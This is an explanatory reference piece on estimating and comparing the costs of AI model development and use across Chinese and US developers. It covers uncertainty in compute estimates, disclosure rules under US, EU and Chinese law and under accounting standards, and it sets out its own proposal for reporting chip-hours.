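TechRadar's *China's up to 100x cost advantage is reshaping the AI race* is an opinion article by Matvii Diadkov, founder of Bitmedia Labs, based on an analysis of 33 models. The "cost" in its headline is the cost of using a model, not developing one. The claim of an up to 100x advantage can be true for a well-chosen pair, such as DeepSeek's V4-Flash and Claude Fable 5, which cost $0.03 and $3.15 for the same complex task in a test cited in Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026).

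Other pairs give much smaller ratios. Fortune (2026) listed July prices per million tokens of output as $50 for Claude Fable 5, $15 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Claude was thus 3, 11 or 57 times as expensive, depending on the Chinese model. V4-Pro's price had fallen by three-quarters since April, from $3.48, although the money to develop it had already been spent.

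The price gap also narrows when the models compared have similar ability. Ameya Kanitkar, cofounder of the measurement company Larridin, told Osmonbekov that some Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of US ones. His estimate doesn't cover training costs.

### OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

Development compute is one of the few cost categories that can be compared across companies. Denain and Wu put it at $5 billion for OpenAI, $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, so OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai.

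The boundaries match fairly well, but OpenAI's figure is for 2024 and the Chinese companies' periods run into 2025. OpenAI's spending was growing, so using the same months would probably widen the gap. The gap would be narrower if the Chinese totals are too low. For example, extending MiniMax's nine-month figure to a full year at the same monthly rate gives about $190 million, and OpenAI's spending would be 26 times that. If OpenAI's true total was $6 billion, the ratio could be as high as 43.

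No plausible correction would change the conclusion that OpenAI spent far more. But the ratio doesn't measure what the money produced. OpenAI's spending would have risen by a similar amount whether it had trained every model twice and thrown one copy away or trained twice as many useful models, so the ratio can't distinguish waste from greater output. It also reflects how much money and how many chips each company could get.

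Comparing only the final training runs has the same problem. The published shares imply that these runs cost about $480 million at OpenAI, $32 million at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai, but the companies trained different numbers of models, of different sizes and abilities. A test of efficiency would compare how much computing each company needed to reach the same score at about the same date.

### Combining the uncertainties

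Chip-hours, the hourly price and the final run's share each add uncertainty to an estimate of development compute. The table applies illustrative ranges to V3, each meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. The chip-hours vary by about 10% to allow for different ways of counting. The price range is the one Denain and Wu used, and the range for the share covers most of the estimates for other developers.

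| Input | Lower-cost case | Middle | Higher-cost case | Part of the total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 2.53 million | 2.79 million | 3.07 million | 1% |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 | 20% |
| Final run's share | 28% | 14% | 7% | 79% |
| V3's development compute | $14 million | $42 million | $132 million | |

Combining the three low cases gives $14 million, and combining the three high cases gives $132 million. This method takes a minute and needs no software, but it exaggerates the uncertainty because the three inputs are unlikely to all be off in the same direction.

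A simulation gives a fairer range. A computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the cost, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst then discards the lowest and highest tenths of the results. If the inputs are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve, a short formula gives the same answer. The three inputs in the table vary from their middle values by factors of 1.10, 1.41 and 2, so:

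*combined factor = exp √[(ln 1.10)² + (ln 1.41)² + (ln 2)²] ≈ 2.2*

Dividing and multiplying $42 million by the combined factor of 2.2 gives a range of $19 million to $92 million. The last column of the table shows how much each squared term contributes to the sum in the same formula. Knowing the price exactly would reduce the combined factor only to 2.0. Knowing the final run's share would reduce it to 1.4, so records of experiments would help far more than a better price index.

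When a developer doesn't disclose its chip-hours, they become the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate. Suppose an outsider knows the number of operations only to within a factor of two and assumes a FLOP utilisation of 15% to 35%, with the same price and share as before. The combined factor rises to about 3.1, so the high end of the range is more than nine times the low end. Just over half of the uncertainty comes from the chip-hours.

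When comparing models from different dates, the yearly efficiency gain can matter more than any of these. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives an example from a different problem, whether AI research could accelerate itself without more chips. In that simulation, learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24%. Tadepalli also notes that existing estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude.

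### When a ratio has no direction

A ratio of two costs can be less uncertain than either cost, because errors in shared inputs cancel. If an analyst applies one rental price to both developers, an error in that price changes both totals by the same percentage and leaves the ratio unchanged. Errors in the final run's share of development compute usually don't cancel, because that share may differ between developers. If the two shares are independent and have the ranges above, the ratio of the developers' development compute is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 in each direction.

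The 11-fold ratio of chip-hours between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 becomes a range from 4 to 30 when uncertainty is included. Llama almost certainly took more development compute, but how much more is unclear.

V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are much closer. V3 used 1.3 times as many chip-hours, and if both counts are accurate to within 10%, its final run was larger. But the ratio of their development compute could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.6. This range includes 1, so the evidence doesn't show which model took more computing to develop, and it doesn't support a headline calling either one cheaper.

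The result depends on treating the two shares as independent. If the developers use similar proportions of their compute for experiments, much of the uncertainty cancels out, and the 1.3-fold ratio may be roughly right for development compute as well. An analyst who assumes this should say so, because without that assumption the comparison doesn't show which developer used more compute.

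## What developers would have to report

The largest uncertainty in V3's development cost is how many chip-hours DeepSeek used for experiments and failed runs, a number it could look up in its own records. Several governments have written laws that refer to training cost or training compute, and accounting boards are changing how companies break down their expenses. Almost none of these rules would give readers that number, though some would provide other missing information.

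### Laws that define a model by its cost

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most expensive AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers to calculate the cost at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. It set a lower limit of $10 million for models made by training a covered model further. This would have made notional rent a legal test, with the same price whether developers owned or rented their chips.

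The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, copied the idea and kept the $100 million limit. It defined "compute cost" as the cost of the final training run alone, at the average published price of US cloud computing when the run began. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 covers almost the same costs. The act also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. V3 would have exceeded that amount, but this rule applied only if the teacher model had passed the limits of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million.

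Both definitions leave the price open. In October 2026, $100 million bought about 36 million H100-hours at the average transaction price, 28 million at the median advertised price and 15 million at Amazon's list price. New York's reference to "published" prices favours the higher prices, which developers with long contracts do not pay. When the US government called for a commodity-like market for computing in July 2025, market sources told MeriTalk that no such market existed. A developer that trained on Huawei's chips would have had no US cloud price to apply.

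Neither SB 1047 nor the New York act would have required a developer to publish the cost it calculated. The developer would have used that figure to decide whether the law applied, and a reader could have learned at most that a model cost more than $100 million. SB 1047's annual audit covered safety duties, and the New York act only required developers to conduct their own yearly review, so no auditor would have checked the cost calculation itself.

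New York then dropped the cost test when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Cooley describes in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the law California adopted after the veto, which took effect in January 2026. The New York law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and places heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

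The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model with its release date, languages, kinds of output and intended uses, but not its compute or cost. New York will also publish a list of large frontier developers that have filed ownership details. A company's presence on that list implies that it has trained, or has begun to train, at least one model above 10²⁶ operations. The notional rent of such a run is at least $160 million with the standard inputs, or $80 million in FP8, but the list does not identify the model.

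The state office in charge of the law may consider further reporting requirements if they help safety and transparency, and could conceivably ask for chip-hours. But a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would still exclude cheaper models, whose costs people argue about most. These include V3, gpt-oss-120b and, going by Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026, most of the Claude models released that year.

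### Two bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, has the broadest legal definition of development cost. It counts everything a company and its affiliates pay for AI development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation over 36 months. Spending counts whether the company expenses, capitalises or amortises it, which removes the difference between accounting standards that makes company accounts hard to compare. A developer of a frontier model is "large" if it has at least $1 billion of such spending and revenue above $50 million. It is "very large" at $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue.

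DeepSeek reportedly spent about $1.6 billion on infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026 and had revenue of about $70 million, so it may already exceed both limits for a large developer. But some of that infrastructure serves users, and the definitions include no rule for dividing shared chips between development and inference. DeepSeek would probably not be covered anyway, because pre-training V4-Pro took less than a tenth of 10²⁶ operations.

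The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no duty to publish the spending figure. Large developers would have to register and pay for a yearly audit, but the audit would check whether they follow their own safety framework. The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations of the same kind. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the bill's main sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November. The bill lapses if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

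A less prominent bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), would give readers more information. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission to collect information on the computing power used to train and operate a model. Separate figures for training and operation would show how a developer divides its computing between the two, which Anthropic's accounts do not. The bill would let developers withhold information for reasons such as cybersecurity and national security, but it does not list trade secrets as a reason.

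The bill's term "computational power" could mean operations, chip-hours or the number of chips. The commission would decide how much of the information the public sees. The bill exempts fully open-source models, but DeepSeek and OpenAI released the weights of V3 and gpt-oss-120b without the training data, so it is debatable whether either model would be exempt.

### What regulators in Europe and China collect

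The European Union already requires figures close to those an analyst needs. Annex XI of its AI Act requires the number of operations used to train a model, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. It applies to general-purpose models, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as typically models that can generate language, images or video and were trained with more than 10²³ operations. V3's pre-training took about 33 times that many operations.

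Developers give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, and the public does not see it. Customers who build products on a model receive different documents. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the model's tasks, acceptable uses and release date among the contents, but not training compute or energy.

An official with the Annex XI figures for V3 could work out its chip-hours. Pre-training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations over about 54 days, an average of 7 × 10¹⁷ per second. 2,048 chips running at 35% of their BF16 peak would reach that speed, but so would 1,024 chips at 70%. The official could tell which from the energy used. If each chip and its share of the data centre drew 1.07 kilowatts, based on Epoch AI's assumptions about load and cooling, 2,048 chips would have used about 2.9 gigawatt-hours and 1,024 chips about half as much. This works only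 if the developer measured its energy use. When consumption is unknown, Annex XI allows the developer to estimate it from the computing resources used, and such an estimate adds no independent evidence.

In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines with an annex on what to count as training compute and how to estimate it. Training compute includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A developer may estimate it from its hardware or from the model's design. The hardware method requires the number of chips, their running time and their utilisation, so a developer that uses it has already worked out its chip-hours. But the guidelines count only computing that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, which seems to leave out experiments on other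 models.

A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model must also notify the Commission within two weeks and explain its compute estimate and method, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. By the rule of thumb, pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, only 3% below the limit. Post-training and synthetic data probably bring the total above the limit, in which case DeepSeek would have to notify the Commission if it offers the model in the EU.

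Neither V3 nor gpt-oss-120b is likely to have complete documentation under the EU AI Act yet. The act gives developers until August 2027 to document models that were on the market before August 2025, including V3. It exempts free and open-source models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations from the documentation duty, and gpt-oss-120b, which has a standard open licence, probably qualifies.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Regulators can also ask about the source, size and type of training data and the rules for labelling it. The rules don't require developers to report chip-hours, energy or cost. The public register identifies services and their providers, so readers cannot calculate costs from it.

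### Company accounts and national statistics

A new US accounting standard, ASU 2024-03, will make staff costs easier to find. It requires listed companies to separate employee pay, depreciation, amortisation and purchases of inventory within each main expense heading in the notes to their accounts. For most companies, it first applies to 2027, so the first figures will appear in early 2028. Readers will then see how much of Anthropic's research and development expense is pay, which its prospectus figures included in a large residual.

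However, the required categories don't include computing. The cost of chips a developer owns will appear under depreciation, while cloud rent will fall into a remainder that the company has to describe only in words. Two developers that used the same number of chip-hours could therefore report very different breakdowns if one bought its chips and the other rented them.

The international standard IFRS 18 takes effect for financial years beginning in 2027, and Hong Kong has adopted an equivalent. Companies that group expenses by purpose will have to show how much depreciation, amortisation and staff cost each heading contains. From 2028, readers should be able to compare research pay at Anthropic directly with research pay at MiniMax or Z.ai.

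Accounting boards are also reconsidering their rules for intangible assets, such as software and patents. The International Accounting Standards Board began a broad review of its standard in 2024, and its US counterpart has consulted on the same subject. A rule on spending that companies do not record as an asset could be useful, because this includes most research into AI models. But a broad review takes years, and neither board is designing its rules to show the cost of a particular model.

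Stock exchange listings have produced better evidence so far. Denain and Wu say the main constraint on their research is the lack of reliable data on compute spending, and that listing documents are their best source. Hong Kong's special listing rules for technology companies require them to have spent a minimum share of their operating expenditure on research and development. US rules require a company to discuss costs that matter to investors. Neither market requires a standard line item for computing costs, so each company decides how much of those costs to show and what to include.

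Statisticians face the same problem when they measure a whole economy. The 2025 System of National Accounts, the international manual behind GDP figures, identifies AI as a separate kind of software. When software made in-house has no market price, statisticians value it by adding up the costs of making it. These costs include pay, purchased services, wear on equipment and a return on capital, much as in the owner's formula for a chip.

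Most countries will not adopt the new manual until around 2030. Once they do, a reader may be able to compare the total amounts that Chinese and US organisations spend on making AI software. Statistical offices keep individual companies' answers confidential, so the totals will not show the cost of any one model.

### Voluntary reporting

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more of the missing items than any of these laws, but it only scores disclosure. A developer earns a point for disclosing its training compute, whatever the amount, and readers still have to find the number in the developer's documents. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. According to the index, companies were especially opaque about training data and training compute.

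Fully open developers publish the actual numbers. The Allen Institute's records for Olmo 3 separate experiments from final runs at every stage, which no law discussed here requires. *A Full Accounting of Models' GPU Use* also reports a total energy use of about 12.3 gigawatt-hours, which the researchers calculated by measuring the chips' electricity use at intervals of less than a second and scaling it up to include cooling and other equipment. The Allen Institute is a non-profit with no product to protect, so it can publish such records more easily than OpenAI or DeepSeek, but its work shows that a developer can keep them.

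### A minimum disclosure

The following list is this reference's own proposal, and no regulator or accounting board has adopted it. For each model, a developer would report:

1. The legal entity that bore the costs, any affiliate that supplied chips, and the first and last day of the period.
2. The final run's chip-hours, by type of chip and stage of training, and whether they include idle time, restarts and set-up.
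3. The chip-hours of experiments, failed runs and synthetic data, by type of chip.
4. Whether it owned, leased or rented the chips, and the basis of any price it gives.
5. The rule it used to divide computing that served several models.
6. The staff-years spent on the model.
7. What it paid for data, and which other companies' models supplied training examples, with the amount of output and the fees.
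8. Any subsidies, including computing vouchers, free use of public supercomputers and discounts from investors.

A dollar total would be optional, because readers can apply their own price to the chip-hours. A blank must mean "not disclosed", and developers would enter zero only for costs they know to be zero. Once a year, each developer would also report its total chip-hours, including inference and work on unreleased models. The chip-hours reported for individual models could not add up to more than that total.

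The next table fills in the list from what DeepSeek and OpenAI have published.

| Item | DeepSeek-V3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Entity and period | DeepSeek; about two months of training; exact dates and affiliates' share blank | OpenAI; dates blank |
| Final run's chip-hours | H800: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for longer inputs, 5,000 for post-training | H100: 2.1 million; stages blank |
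| Experiments, failed runs and synthetic data | Blank | Blank |
| Owned, leased or rented; price basis | "Our cluster"; assumed rent of $2 an hour; ownership blank | Blank |
| Rule for shared computing | Blank | Blank |
| Staff-years | Blank | Blank |
| Data and other models' output | 14.8 trillion tokens; some OpenAI output in web pages, unintentionally by DeepSeek's account; costs blank | "Trillions of tokens"; the rest blank |
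| Subsidies | Blank | Blank |

DeepSeek's entry for final chip-hours lacks only the counting method. OpenAI has not completed any row. A breakdown of hours by stage would take OpenAI little effort and would show whether reinforcement learning explains why gpt-oss-120b took so many hours for a model that uses so few parameters per token.

The third row matters most for V3. If DeepSeek disclosed the experiment hours and the central estimate of V3's development compute stayed at $42 million, the range would narrow from $19–92 million to about $29–60 million. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the price per chip-hour, which doesn't affect comparisons made in chip-hours instead of dollars.

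### Trade secrets and selective reporting

Developers have reason to keep some of these figures private. Chip-hours for each stage would show rivals how a developer divides its computing between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Combined with the number of training tokens, they would also help rivals estimate the size of a model whose design is secret. The total for experiments reveals much less, because it doesn't show which ideas the developer tried or which worked. Publishing the figures six months after a release would make them less useful to competitors.

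Ranges would reveal less than exact figures and still help readers. Suppose DeepSeek reported only that V3's final run took between 10% and 20% of its development compute. The combined uncertainty factor would fall from 2.2 to about 1.6, giving a development cost of roughly $26 million to $69 million. A related California law, AB 2013, already requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and lets them give the number of data points as a range.

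New York's amended act lets a developer remove trade secrets from documents it publishes, but the developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. Applying the same rule to cost reports would distinguish a developer that withholds a number from one that never recorded it.

Some Chinese developers may have another reason not to disclose details. Liang Wenfeng's leaked remark about "noncompliant chips" suggests that an honest list of chip types could expose a company or its suppliers to US penalties. A developer in that position could report its chip hours as H100 equivalents, but readers would have to trust its conversion. Such a developer seems unlikely to follow any disclosure rule willingly.

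Under a voluntary scheme, developers can report only the models and stages that make them look efficient. DeepSeek's $294,000 figure for R1, for example, was true but covered a small part of the work. The yearly total in the proposal would make selective reporting harder. A developer could still move computing hours from a model's final run to its experiments, or from one model to another, but the company's total would still include them.

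Tying penalties to reported figures would give developers more reason to understate them. An early draft of the RAISE Act based fines on a company's computing spending and headcount. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* objected that this penalised the resources behind research. The cost thresholds in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act created a similar incentive, since a developer that put its own cost at $99 million would have avoided the law. Regulators should therefore keep cost reports separate from the tests that decide fines and safety duties.

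### Burden and reach

Most large developers almost certainly already have the data for the chip-hour items, because the software that assigns jobs to chips records when each job starts and stops. One lobbying paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, argues that compute is practical to track partly because developers need the figure anyway to work out their energy use. Labelling jobs consistently as experiments or final runs is harder. It takes little work if developers do it from the start of a project, but reconstructing the labels two years later may be impossible.

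Staff-years are harder to report because researchers often work on several models at once. But tax authorities already require similar records. Chinese companies that claim the extra tax deduction for research must keep separate records of research costs for each project, and US companies that claim the research tax credit must be able to substantiate the staff time they include. Small developers could report only the final run, its chips and any earlier model they built on. Those details would have been enough to classify the 76,000 chip-hours of the South-East Asian version of Llama.

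No single government can require all of this from every developer. New York's law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. Hong Kong's exchange can set conditions for MiniMax and Z.ai, but for DeepSeek only if it lists there. The EU is in the best position because its rules apply to both Chinese and US models offered in Europe. Large customers could also make disclosure a condition of purchase. None of these has much power over a company that posts its model weights online, sells nothing abroad and has no foreign assets.

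If neither developer publishes the final run's share of its development compute, the ratio of their totals is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. If even one published its share, the factor would fall to about 2.0. For V3 and gpt-oss-120b, for example, the ratio could still be anywhere from about 0.65 to 2.7, so readers would not know which took more computing to develop.

### Checking the figures

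A published number is of limited use if nobody can check it, and nobody has audited the chip-hours reported for V3. Different records can support different parts of the disclosure.

Cloud invoices are the best evidence for rented chips, because the supplier holds a matching copy. They show the hours reserved and the price paid, so an auditor could confirm the fourth item and the yearly total. They do not show what the customer did with the chips. Where the supplier is also an investor, as Microsoft is in OpenAI, the auditor would need to check whether an unrelated customer would have paid the same price.

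If a developer owns its chips, electricity records can provide a rough check on the GPU-hours it reports. Olmo 3 used 12.3 gigawatt-hours over about 13.2 million GPU-hours on two kinds of chip, or 0.93 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour. At that rate, V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours would have used 2.6 gigawatt-hours, while Epoch AI's assumptions give 3.0. Because these estimates differ by about 15%, an auditor could use a meter reading to catch a developer that left out half its hours, but not one that left out a tenth. The auditor would also need either a meter that covers only the cluster or records that separate the cluster's electricity use from the rest of the building's.

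An auditor could also check the reported chip-hours against the number of operations. V3 passes this check because its figures imply a utilisation of 35%, which is good but believable. A result of 90% would mean that the developer had left out hours or overstated the operations. The check needs a common method for counting operations, but the EU study *Training compute thresholds* concludes that standard methods are still missing, especially for complex model designs.

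Auditors could do this work, since they already check companies' greenhouse gas figures, which also come from meters and conversion factors. But New York's amended act does not require audits, according to Cooley, and the FRONTIER Act's audits would cover computing records only if a safety framework mentioned them.

Confidential filing would help protect developers' secrets but would not help the public compare costs. The Commission can ask for V4-Pro's training compute and method without making them public. It could publish the range of final-run shares across developers without naming them, but it would first have to collect experiment hours. Because there are so few large developers, it would also have to use wide ranges to avoid identifying them.

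The split between experiments and final runs is the item readers need most and the hardest to verify. Invoices and meters cover both, and only the developer's own job records separate them. An auditor could select jobs at random and compare their labels with the saved versions of the model, which show when a long training run was in progress. Classifying a restarted run would still require judgement. If a developer abandons a run after three weeks and starts again from a version saved in the second week, the first two weeks count toward the final model and the third counts as a failed run.
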